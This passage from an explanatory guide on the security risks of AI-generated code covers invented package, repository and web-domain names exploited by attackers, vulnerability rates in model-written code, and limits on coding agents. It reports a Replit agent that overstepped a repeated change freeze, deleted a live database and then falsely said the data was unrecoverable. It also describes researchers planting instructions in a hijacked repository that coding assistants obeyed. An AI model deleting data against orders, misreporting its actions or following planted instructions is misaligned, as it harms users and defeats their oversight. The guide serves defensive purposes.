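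Only 13% of the invented package names were within two characters of an existing one, so a filter designed to catch typosquatting would let most of them through. About 9% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. A developer who searches the web for one of those names will find a genuine project, but the Python installer will fetch whatever someone has registered under that name on PyPI.

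Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages. Three were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had made up themselves, and the fourth called almost everything valid. Checking names by asking a model will therefore miss some bad ones, and it can't show who has published a package since the model's training ended.

Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In the fourth version of the study, from November 2026, the models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned across 199,840 answers. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study, had invented 3.6% of the packages it named, so the newer models were not clearly better.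 The main change was that DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the others.

These rates replace higher ones in Churilov's earlier versions (4.6% to 6.1%), which had counted some correct code as invented. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code. For example, programmers install scikit-learn but import it as sklearn. A simple comparison with the registry's list may therefore count a correct import as a mistake.

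Small models invent package names more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, a 2026 study, reports that on average, eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 names it produced. Giving the models retrieved reference material lowered the average to 11.5%.

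The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that developers can run on their own machines. After a retry, their detector still found suspect packages in 0% to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% of tasks written as bait, such as requests for the newest and most capable library for some purpose. In Churilov's data, models invented package names about twice as often for prompts written by a model as for real Stack Overflow questions. The rate should therefore be at the low end when a developer asks a leading model for an everyday script, and far higher for requests to a small local model for an obscure library.

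Churilov's figures could also be too high or too low for current use. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the measured rates. But several of the five models were smaller or older than their makers' best by that time, and the study did not cover agents that look packages up before suggesting them.

### How many invented names attackers claim

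In November 2026, about six months after collecting the answers, Churilov checked the registries again. Of the 2,282 distinct names the models had invented, 25 (1.1%) now belonged to a package. One of these packages had carried malware, which npm had since removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and some of their publishers may be researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers out.

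The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the tests began. The registries had already removed the malware, and npm has put its own placeholders under 13 of the names so that attackers can't reuse them. Slopsquatters may not have published the original malware, because typosquatters and other impostors also pick plausible names.

All five models, from four providers, invented the same 104 package names, but outsiders can't register all of them. Four of the names are in a section of npm reserved for one organisation, and PyPI's security team found that only 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list were open to registration.

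Churilov also published the list of shared names by accident, one day after reporting it privately to PyPI and a security firm. The list stayed public for six months, which allowed a test of whether exposure attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, as were 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study was too small to detect an increase unless the rate rose from 1% to at least about 10%. The archive containing the list was also downloaded only 20 times, so few people seem to have seen it.

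### A rough estimate of the danger

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model's answer names a malicious package. Suppose that 3% of answers contain an invented package, that someone registers 1.1% of the invented names within six months, and that one registration in 25 carries malware:

**0.03 × 0.011 × 0.04 = 0.0000132, or about 13 answers per million**

The example company with 10,000 AI outputs a year would get such an answer about once in eight years, even if all its outputs were answers to coding questions like these. The package would do harm only if someone installed it. The hypothetical rates in the earlier example come to 1,000 per million outputs before any checking, but they cover every kind of error.

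The estimate may be far off, partly because it treats every invented name as equally common. The 104 shared names are under 5% of the distinct names but account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. On average, each shared name appeared 26 times in Churilov's 199,840 answers, while each of the other names appeared fewer than two times. The one registration with known malware was not among the shared names. If the attacker had chosen a typical shared name, it would have appeared in about 130 answers per million.

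The 22 uninspected packages matter even more. Counting them as harmless gives 13 per million, and counting them all as malicious gives about 300.

| Assumption | Answers naming a malicious package, per million |
|---|---|
| Only the known case is malicious, and its name is of average frequency | 13 |
| Only one package is malicious, but it has a typical shared name | 130 |
| The known case and all 22 uninspected packages are malicious | 300 |

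Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had it when the model answered, so the 1.1% leaves out names that attackers had claimed before April 2026, which lowers the result. The calculation also treats each malicious package as if it had been available for the whole period, which raises the result. Most of the packages were registered weeks or months into the period, and npm took down the one known to carry malware.

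The estimate could therefore be off by a factor of ten or more. It suggests that slopsquatting rarely affects any one developer but is still attractive to attackers, because a package is free to upload and can stay available until some of the millions of users install it by mistake.

### Repositories and agent skills

Models are much worse at repository addresses. A repository stores a project's code and its history online. On GitHub, a popular host, its address combines the owner's account name with the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so when they tell a coding agent to clone a project (download a copy), the model has to supply the owner's account name.

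Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the command to clone each of 15 popular projects, querying each model 100 times per project. For five projects from 2018 or earlier, the models gave the wrong address 0.9% of the time. For ten projects from 2025 that were trending on GitHub, they were wrong 92.4% of the time, most likely because these projects were missing from their training data. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model named an owner that did not exist on GitHub, so an attacker could have created that account. Often the model had repeated the project's name as the owner's name, which an attacker can guess without querying any model.

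According to the paper's abstract, the rate of such inventions peaks at 85% for cloning repositories and 100% for installing skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new instructions and tools. Some of the paper's detailed results for cloning are higher than 85%. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

These rates are all for models without web access. Spira and colleagues also tested Cursor's command-line agent, which can search the web. When it searched before cloning, 6.6% of the addresses were wrong, compared with 99.1% when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs, and small changes in wording greatly affected how often it searched. Changing "clone" to "print a shell command to clone" cut the search rate from 99% to 2% with one model and raised it from 21% to 49% with another. Users can't rely on the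 agent to search unprompted, but they can avoid the problem by pasting in the full address from the project's own site.

The consequences can also be worse than those of a bad package. Spira and colleagues registered one of the invented addresses, planted instructions in a copy of the project, and tested six coding assistants against it. The assistants fetched the copy and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the type of attack. The attack combines the model's mistake with prompt injection.

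For skills, the researchers used ClawHub, a marketplace where each skill has a displayed title and a separate identifier. They asked an agent to install 14 skills by title, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts (91%), the agent chose an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills whose titles seemed likely to confuse an agent, for example because the title differed from the identifier, so the rate for a randomly chosen skill is probably much lower. Searching is a weaker defence here because ClawHub ranks results partly by the publisher's description, and an attacker can write a description that matches the request.

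Skills can also spread invented package names. In the react-codeshift case, a model had apparently made up an npm name by blending the names of two real tools. People copied skill files containing the name from one repository to another, and a security researcher then claimed it before an attacker could. An agent that followed those files didn't need to hallucinate the name itself, because the files already contained the instruction to run the package.

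The platforms seem unlikely to solve this soon. GitHub told Spira and colleagues that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and several AI companies ruled the reports out of scope for their bug-bounty programmes. ClawHub, however, said it was considering reserving high-risk names.

### Invented web addresses

The largest count of phantom domains comes from Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, which the security company Palo Alto Networks published in June 2026. Unit 42 sent two models 685,339 queries about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million distinct web addresses. About 37% of the addresses led nowhere, and from these Unit 42 derived roughly 250,000 domains that were still available to register. Another 13,229 addresses (0.6%) were already recorded as malicious, mostly for distributing malware.

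These rates are a poor guide to how a current chatbot answers an ordinary question. Both models were small, low-cost versions from 2025, and the researchers designed their prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. For example, a model asked for the administration page of a service that has none may invent an address. Raising the temperature from the middle of three settings to the highest increased the share of dead addresses from 33% to 43%.

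The figure of 250,000 is also hard to reconcile with another in the same report. Unit 42 classed only about 87,630 of the addresses as having a wholly unregistered root domain. Each address has only one root domain, so an attacker could buy at most that many domains from this group. Unit 42 doesn't explain where the rest of the 250,000 come from.

Unit 42 then watched for registrations. In one case, both models had invented addresses on a domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace, and 23 days later someone registered the domain and used it for phishing. In another, the domain was registered after 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app. Unit 42 considers such cases evidence that attackers are exploiting hallucinations. The cases do show that models and criminals arrive at the same names, but phishers have always chosen plausible names, and Unit 42 reports no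 victim who reached one of these sites through an AI answer. Some registrations would also occur by coincidence in a list of that size, and the report doesn't compare it with equally plausible names that models did not produce. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this threat, which is another reason to wait for independent evidence.

A new phishing domain gets past many filters, however the victim reaches it, because block lists and reputation scores depend on earlier reports. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers put up the malicious content within hours of registering the domain.

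### Why "it exists" proves nothing

Checking that a package exists cannot detect slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package name that an AI model invented. An invented package can do harm only after someone has registered it, and by then it passes the check. The check stops only installations that would have failed anyway. Similarly, a repository that clones successfully or a web address that loads may still be an attacker's.

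Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 package suggestions as suspect, and half of those packages were already on PyPI. A developer who checked only whether a package existed would have accepted that half. Raj and Sahu did not audit these packages individually, and some are probably small but legitimate projects, so the result is not a count of attacks.

A failed lookup shows that the model made the name up, so the developer should delete it right away from the code, the installation notes and any list of dependencies. Among the unpublished names in Churilov's study, half of the registrations came 89 days or more after the count began, so an install command that fails harmlessly today may fetch an attacker's package in three months.

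Attackers can just as easily add other reassuring signs, such as a professional description, instructions copied from a real project and a link to that project's repository. A download count is also weak evidence, since people downloaded Lanyado's test package too. Good evidence has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control.

### The checks, in order

The developer should start with the official documentation of the project that the package is supposed to belong to, and copy the install command from there. They should reach the documentation by a route that the model didn't supply, such as a bookmark or a link from a tool already in use. A mention of the package by a trusted project is good evidence. The package's own page isn't, even if it names a trusted project, because the package's publisher wrote it. A tutorial or skill file by someone else isn't enough either, as the huggingface-cli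 and react-codeshift cases show. For a repository, the official site should give the full address, including the owner. For a bank or postal service, the safe route is its app, a printed card or a previously saved address.

If the documentation leaves any doubt, the next check is whether the account that publishes the package also publishes the project's other packages. On npm, some names begin with an organisation's prefix, and only that organisation can publish under it. A correct prefix therefore confirms the owner, but a model can produce a made-up prefix too. Raj and Sahu found that a simple rule, which flagged packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a link to a GitHub repository, did as well as their machine-learning classifier. However, their test sets were tiny, and they did not test the rule against attackers who fill in those fields. The repository's own documentation also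 needs to name the package.

A package that attackers created to exploit a model's mistake will often be recent, with one or two releases and little sign of other users. If the assistant describes such a package as the standard tool for the job, the mismatch is a strong warning. Genuine new packages look the same, so a short history is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack. A long history doesn't prove safety, because attackers sometimes take over abandoned projects. Age doesn't prove that a domain is safe either. One phishing domain in Unit 42's report, which imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, had been registered for 11 months before the models produced its name.

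Once a package has passed these checks, the developer should pin it, which means recording the exact version and, ideally, a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Later installations will then fetch the same file or fail. Pinning protects against a harmless package that turns malicious in a later release, and it stops an agent from switching to another version unnoticed. It doesn't protect against a package that was already malicious when first installed, so the identity checks should come first.

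An organisation can go further and let its machines install packages only from an approved list, usually through a private mirror, an internal server that holds copies of reviewed packages. An invented name then fails even if an attacker has registered it publicly and the developer isn't paying attention. This is a large advantage given how few dangerous commands people caught in Anthropic's test, and it applies equally when a coding agent does the installing. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and reactive because they need constant updating. The criticism is fair, and a slow approval process will tempt developers to work around it. The mirror must also be the installer's only source. If the installer turns to the public registry whenever the mirror lacks a name, it will install any invented name that an attacker has registered there.

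Organisations that can't review every package can set their installers to refuse any package or version less than, say, two weeks old. This gives registries and security firms time to find and remove malware. The same rule can block newly registered web domains, which would stop the phishing sites that went live within hours. Waiting works only if someone else examines the package in the meantime, and few people may ever look at one with a handful of downloads. It also delays urgent security fixes, so someone needs the authority to grant exceptions after checking the package's name, owner and history.

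## Checking generated code for vulnerabilities

Even when a program uses only genuine packages, the code that the model writes around them can have security flaws. Developers can't look up whether that code is correct in a registry or official document, so they usually run it to see whether it works. This shows whether the program does what its users want, but it can miss other behavior that attackers could exploit.

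### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a bank asks a coding assistant for a web page where customers can read their statements. The assistant writes this function in Python, using the web framework Flask:

```python
@app.get("/statements/<int:statement_id>")
@login_required
def get_statement(statement_id):
    statement = Statement.query.get_or_404(statement_id)
    return jsonify(statement.to_dict())
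```

The second line turns away anyone who has not logged in. The rest looks up the statement whose number appears in the web address and sends it back. The assistant also supplies a test, in which Alice opens statement 1001, which is hers:

```python
def test_owner_can_read(client):
    log_in(client, "alice")
    assert client.get("/statements/1001").status_code == 200
```

The test passes, and a developer who tries the page by hand sees the right statement. But the function never checks whether the person requesting a statement owns it. Bob can log in to his own account, change the number in the address to 1001 and read Alice's statement. He can fetch everyone else's too with a short script.

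Another test exposes the flaw:

```python
def test_other_customer_cannot_read(client):
    log_in(client, "bob")
    assert client.get("/statements/1001").status_code == 404
```

This test fails, because Bob receives the statement and a status code of 200 ("OK") instead of 404 ("not found"). The repair is to search only among the current customer's own statements:

```python
    statement = Statement.query.filter_by(
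        id=statement_id, owner_id=current_user.id
    ).first_or_404()
```

The team should keep both tests, since a function that refused everybody would pass Bob's.

Ordinary tests miss flaws like this because they cover the intended uses, and each intended use has several unintended variants. Another customer, a visitor who isn't logged in or a bank employee with limited rights might try to read, download, edit or delete the statement. Developers can test all of these cases, but someone has to think of them first. An assistant that overlooked ownership when writing the function may well overlook it again when writing the tests, and then a full set of passing tests adds little assurance. It is safer for a person to list which actions each kind of user must not be able to take, and to have the assistant turn each item into a test.

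### How often models write insecure code

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on tasks where the code could contain a dangerous weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable, a widely quoted figure that Jost, Horstmann and colleagues recount in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026).

The longest-running series of tests since then comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each, the model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own static analysis tool on the result.

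Two of the four flaws let an attacker submit commands as data. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types becomes part of a database command. In cross-site scripting, it becomes code that runs in another visitor's browser. The other two flaws are log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, and weak cryptography.

In July, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56%, almost the same as a year earlier. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) reported its first marked improvement, to an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied at 73%. Almost all the code was syntactically correct in both rounds.

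| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Published overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

With equal numbers of tasks for each flaw, the October rates for individual flaws should average to the overall rate of 62%, but they average 50.5%. The 62% matches the average of the 18 models on the October leaderboard, so the rates for individual flaws probably cover a larger set that includes older models. If so, the newest models do better on some of these flaws than the table shows.

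Veracode attributes most of October's six-point gain to cross-site scripting, but the published rates can't confirm this. The changes in those rates since July would together raise the average by only 1.25 points. Veracode also changed its selection of models, from 11 in July to 18 in October, which may account for part of the gain.

The best score has risen only one point, from the 72% that Veracode (2025) recorded for GPT-5 Mini to 73%, a difference of less than one task in a test of 80. Veracode nevertheless presents 73% as a record that beat a previous high of 68%. Mid-range scores improved more, with ten of the 18 models now above 60%, compared with four of the 11 in July.

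Veracode attributes the difference between flaws to how much code the model has to consider. The safe way to write a database query is a standard pattern that fits on one line. To prevent cross-site scripting, the programmer has to trace a visitor's input through the program to where it appears on a page. This explanation is plausible, but the test may also exaggerate the problem. Many web frameworks neutralise such input automatically when they build the page, and a reader can't tell from a function written on its own whether the surrounding program does so.

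The average also depends heavily on which flaws the tasks cover. Without log injection, which usually does less damage than SQL injection, October's rates would average 63% instead of 50.5%. None of the tasks covers access control, so a model could score 100% and still write the bank's statement page without the ownership check.

Veracode's commercial interest matters most in its advice. Chris Wysopal, one of its founders, argues that a mid-tier model with Veracode scanning is safer than a frontier model with no verification. That is true almost by definition on this benchmark, because it uses Veracode's own scanner to identify flaws and counts any flaw the scanner misses as a pass.

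Researchers using other tools have also found many flaws. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks from a public set built around known weaknesses, then scanned the results with CodeQL and Bandit. The share of first drafts with no findings ranged from 31% for Haiku 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.8. A higher version number did not guarantee better results, as Sonnet 5 scored 35% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 47%.

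A model's rank on one security test is a poor guide to its rank on another. In November 2026 Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding training, published results from more than 15,000 apps that it had AI models build. Its risk score for Claude Opus 5.5 was more than twice that of the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna (43.6 against 19.4) when neither had security instructions. Veracode had ranked Opus as the more secure of the two, at 73% to Luna's 66%. A team that chooses a model for its security score should test it on the kind of code the team writes.

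Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Secure Code Warrior reports that vague requests for secure code did little, while detailed rules cut the measured risk by an average of 54% for the safer half of the models and 34% for the riskier half. Some of those rules were the company's own, so it has an interest in this result. The difference is still plausible, because a detailed rule such as "return a statement only to its owner" specifies the protection that the bank's page lacked, which "make it secure" does not.

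### Why real repositories look safer

Scans of finished projects give much lower rates. Surikov cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories. A scanner found at least one recognised type of flaw in 12.1% of the files, and Python was the worst language. This rate is less than a third of the failure rate in Veracode's October test, but the two are compatible because they measure different things.

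Veracode deliberately chose tasks that could be done in an insecure way. Most files in a real project offer no such opportunity, because they do things like arrange a page or define a list of colours. Suppose, for example, that a quarter of a project's files involve a decision like those in the benchmark and that the model gets 44% of these decisions wrong. About 11% of the files would contain a flaw, even though the model's error rate on these decisions is the same as in the benchmark.

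Developers may also have improved the files in repositories before publishing them, by giving the model security instructions, rejecting its first draft or running a scanner. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) states that its tests cover raw models, without agents, extra tools or human review. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-код почти всегда работает, но безопасным оказывается лишь в 56% случаев* (2026), Veracode warns against reading its failure rate as the share of vulnerable code in real projects.

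The 12.1% figure may be too low even for the files it covers, because a scanner looking for general patterns will miss many flaws that depend on what a particular program is supposed to allow. On the bank's page, for example, it would miss the flaw unless it had a rule that statements are private. The figure also leaves out files whose authors removed the signs of AI use.

Neither rate directly measures e, the share of outputs with an exploitable error in the expected-loss formula. The benchmark rate is the better estimate when a developer asks for a login form and pastes in the answer. The repository rate is closer for a large project in which people revise most of the code, though a file that a scanner flags is not always exploitable.

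### Do assistants make developers less careful?

Developers might catch a model's mistakes, or might have made the same ones without it, so the model's failure rate alone doesn't show whether they write worse code with its help. Researchers can test this by giving similar developers the same task with and without an assistant.

The early results conflicted. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in three programming languages. Those with access to an OpenAI model wrote less secure code. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students program a shopping list in C, and the rate of security bugs was at most 10% higher with an assistant. In a later study of 25 participants by Asare and colleagues, Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to a harder problem and made no difference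 on an easier one.

The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues chose problems where security was the difficult part, while implementing a shopping list mainly requires handling memory correctly. The studies were also small and used models that are now obsolete. In Perry and colleagues' study, participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the AI's output.

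Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Google's Gemini. They recruited freelance developers through the job site Upwork and assigned each to work without AI, with the free version of Gemini, or with the paid version. Everyone built the same small web application, in which users could register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. Two researchers reviewed each program for five kinds of flaw, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and badly stored passwords, and cross-checked their findings with two scanners.

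Among the 159 participants in the analysis, security did not differ significantly between the three groups, but programming experience significantly improved the score. A company that gives novices an assistant should therefore not expect it to make up for their lack of experience.

Gemini may have had an effect even though the study found no significant difference. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If both versions of Gemini changed the average score equally, a medium-sized effect would be a shift of about half the typical spread between participants' scores. A smaller but still harmful effect could easily have gone undetected.

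Jost and colleagues also excluded 30 people after they had finished, because they had used AI despite being assigned to work without it or had not used their assigned version. This was reasonable, but the remaining groups may therefore differ in more than their tools. The researchers told all participants to pay attention to security, an instruction developers at work often don't get. The five kinds of flaw did not include access control, so a program that let one user delete another's links could still have earned full marks.

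Panorama's *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a study, published in July 2026, in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of how the code worked but did not significantly improve its security, and many participants failed to notice that their solutions were still insecure.

These experiments don't support the general claim that assistants make developers' code less secure, and they give even less support to the idea that assistants make it more secure. In all of them, however, participants worked on a set task and researchers were going to examine the result, so the experiments don't show what happens when nobody intends to read the code.

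### AI code against human code

People write insecure code too, as defenders of coding assistants often point out, so a failure rate of 38% is hard to interpret without knowing how human programmers would do on the same tasks. Many models learned to write insecure code from human code. Veracode suspects that the low pass rate for Java, only 30% in July, is due to the large amount of old Java code in public repositories.

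The most informative comparison comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses records of people's work with coding agents to study code that people and AI tools added to real projects. For each commit, the researchers ran the scanner Semgrep on the project before and after the change and counted the new findings in the files it touched. They compared human-only commits with collaborative ones and with "vibe-coded" ones, where the user describes the desired program in ordinary language and accepts the generated code without close inspection.

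| Who wrote the commit | New findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 |
| People and AI together | 0.15 |
| Vibe-coded | 0.47 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many findings per line as human commits, while the rate for collaborative commits was close to the human rate. The collaborative result agrees with the Gemini experiment, in which developers did about equally well with and without help. Both results suggest that the danger comes mainly from code that people accept without working on it themselves.

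The comparison can't prove this, because nobody assigned the commits at random. People may vibe-code mostly when they build new web apps, where there are more ways to introduce a flaw, and write by hand when they adjust well-tested code. People who vibe-code may also know less about security. In addition, Semgrep's findings are warnings, and not all of them point to exploitable flaws.

Even the small gap between human and collaborative code can matter if AI increases the amount of code. A team that writes 100,000 lines by hand would introduce 12 findings at the human rate. If it used AI to produce 200,000 lines, it would introduce 30 at the collaborative rate. Commits of every kind introduced more findings than they fixed, so findings would accumulate unless someone fixed them separately.

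Other comparisons are weaker. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites the code-review company CodeRabbit's finding that AI code has 1.7 times as many issues as human code, but that ratio covers issues of every kind, not only security flaws. Secure Code Warrior compares its own range of 0.24 to 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of AI code with a figure from Stanford research of roughly 0.08 for human-only commits, but acknowledges that the methods differ. Apps built from scratch for a test would probably have a different rate from small changes to existing projects, even if people had written both.

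### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

*Vibe Security Radar*, maintained by researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), lists publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in AI-written code. It draws on security advisories, which are public notices that describe a vulnerability and usually how to fix it. Many of these vulnerabilities have a CVE number, an identifier in the standard international catalogue.

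Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains that the software starts with the commit that fixed a flaw, uses the project's history to find the commit that introduced it, and checks that earlier commit for traces of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. A language model then judges whether the earlier commit caused the vulnerability, though the lab warns that the model may sometimes misclassify borderline cases.

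The monthly count of vulnerabilities in AI-generated code rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). The total since May 2025 was 78, of which 43 were rated critical or high. The public tracker's coverage ended on 24 March, and Panorama found the same total and end date after mid-July, so it is unknown whether the steep rise continued.

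The total is almost certainly too low. The lab had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% came with a fix it could trace. Among those, it can recognise AI code only if the tool left a signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the lab's Hanqing Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent program that seems to have been heavily vibe-coded and has more than 300 advisories. Most traces of AI had been removed, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimates the real number across all projects at five to ten times the 74 cases confirmed at that point, or roughly 370 to 740. This extrapolates from projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

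For the same reason, the list can't show whether AI code is worse than human code. A vulnerability with no trace of AI may still have come from a model. The rise could reflect more AI-written code, more tools signing their commits, or more researchers looking for flaws, as well as any change in quality. The list also can't rank the tools, because one that always signs its commits will appear more often than one that never does.

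AI tools also help repair vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found direct evidence of AI involvement in the fixes for 448 reviewed advisories across 183 repositories. That is far more than the 78 flaws on the Georgia Tech list, but fixes are easier to count. Advisories often link to the commit that repairs a flaw, whereas researchers have to work out which commit caused it.

A published vulnerability is evidence that users were exposed, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked them. Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that the vulnerabilities his team found "lead to breaches", but the tracker doesn't count break-ins. The listed cases show how serious the exposure could be. In MyTube, a visitor could become an administrator without logging in by registering a passkey (a credential stored on the user's device). In Anchorr, an ordinary user of the chat service Discord could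 extract all of the application's secrets by planting code in a menu. The tracker attributes both flaws to code written with Claude Code, though it can't show whether a person read that code before release.

OpenClaw is a clear example of a largely vibe-coded program with serious flaws. One of its chat connections was meant to accept messages only from people on an approved list, but it checked the sender's display name, so an outsider could get in by adopting an approved name. Another connection let everyone in, instead of no one, when its approved list was empty. A developer who tested either feature with an approved user and a completed list would have seen it work correctly.

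### The order of review

Reviewers rarely have time to examine everything with equal care, so they should start where an outsider could do the most damage with the least effort. For most web applications and agents, this means checking access control first, then untrusted input, secrets and configuration.

The order is a matter of judgement, but the known cases fit it fairly well. Of the ten most recent entries on the Georgia Tech tracker, three concern access control, four concern untrusted input and one is a configuration error. The sample is small, and half of it comes from OpenClaw. Panorama also describes a preliminary study of vibe-coded apps whose recurring flaws included insufficient access checks, unchecked input, exposed secrets and placeholder logic left in the finished product.

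The reviewer should check access control first, because an attacker may need only an ordinary account and a changed number in a web address. The reviewer should list every action the program offers, who may perform it, and on whose data, then try each action without logging in, with a second ordinary account and, if there are different roles, with an account that has fewer rights. The reviewer should send these requests directly to the server, since hiding a button doesn't stop anyone from sending the request behind it. The reviewer should also try empty and missing settings, which would have exposed OpenClaw's empty list. On the bank's site, the same checks apply to the page, the download link and the monthly email.

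To check how the code handles untrusted input, the reviewer traces every value an outsider can influence to the place where the program uses it. These values include form fields, file names, web addresses, messages from other services and the contents of uploaded documents. They are dangerous when used in database queries, web pages, file paths, system commands or requests to other computers. OpenClaw, for example, put an identifier supplied with a media file straight into a file path, so an attacker who controlled the identifier could write files outside the intended folder. Veracode's results suggest paying particular attention to text the program displays to other users. Database queries still need checking even though the results for SQL injection were better, because a pass rate of 84% means about one failure in six.

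Secrets include passwords, access keys and the tokens that programs use to identify themselves. The reviewer should search for them in the code, in the project's history, in logs and in everything the server sends to a browser. A published key needs to be replaced, since deleting it from the latest version leaves it in the history and in any copies. Secrets need their own search even after the reviewer has checked the input. In Anchorr, the planted code was so damaging because one web address returned all of the application's secrets.

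Developers easily overlook configuration because it often sits outside the code they regard as the program. Common mistakes are default passwords, public storage folders, debugging pages left switched on and databases that accept requests from anyone. The application qui, also on the Georgia Tech list, trusted requests from any website. *VibeGuard* describes a leak from Claude Code caused entirely by the packaging settings, which determine what goes into the published product. A reviewer who reads only the source will miss this, so someone should also check what the finished package contains.

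The remaining checks include cryptography, error handling and limits on memory and processing time. One flaw on the Georgia Tech list let a small compressed file expand until it exhausted a program's memory. These problems can be serious, and the order of checks should change to suit the product. For example, a program that encrypts medical files needs its cryptography checked early, while a calculator with no accounts has no access control to review.

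Every repair needs another check, especially if a model wrote it. When Surikov had models fix their own code using security findings, scanner findings fell, but 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new type of finding. After each change, the reviewer should rerun all the tests for forbidden uses, including the tests that passed before.

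## Limiting what an agent can do unchecked

A reviewer can test generated code before anyone uses it, but when a coding agent runs a command, the command takes effect immediately, usually with the access rights of the person who started the agent. If that person can delete the customer database, the agent can too, and a review an hour later may be too late to prevent the loss.

Approval prompts give a person a chance to step in before an agent acts, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. Developers can also set limits before the agent starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. These developers restricted agents in advance and planned tasks with them, in addition to watching them work and reviewing their results. Restrictions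 on access keep working when nobody is paying attention, and several well-documented accidents happened where they were missing.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, an online platform with its own coding agent. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent had direct access to the app's only database, which was used for both development and live data. After some queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted the database, including records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

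The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered. This was false, and SaaStr later recovered it, but the wrong answer nearly stopped the company from trying. After an accident, users should look up the recovery options in the platform's documentation or ask its support staff.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a statement printed by NDTV, and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit then gave apps separate development and live databases and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr accepted some blame for not realising that development and live use had shared one database, but pointed out that the platform had no way to enforce a freeze.

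Replit's current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a read-only copy of it. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so preventing data loss still depends on the user's attention. For example, if the user renames a column and doesn't confirm the new name when asked, publishing deletes the column's data.

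### A clean-up deletes a course platform

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes an accident in February 2026. He was using Claude Code to add a website to the cloud setup that already ran his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he shared the setup, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev managed the setup with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build a second set. He noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

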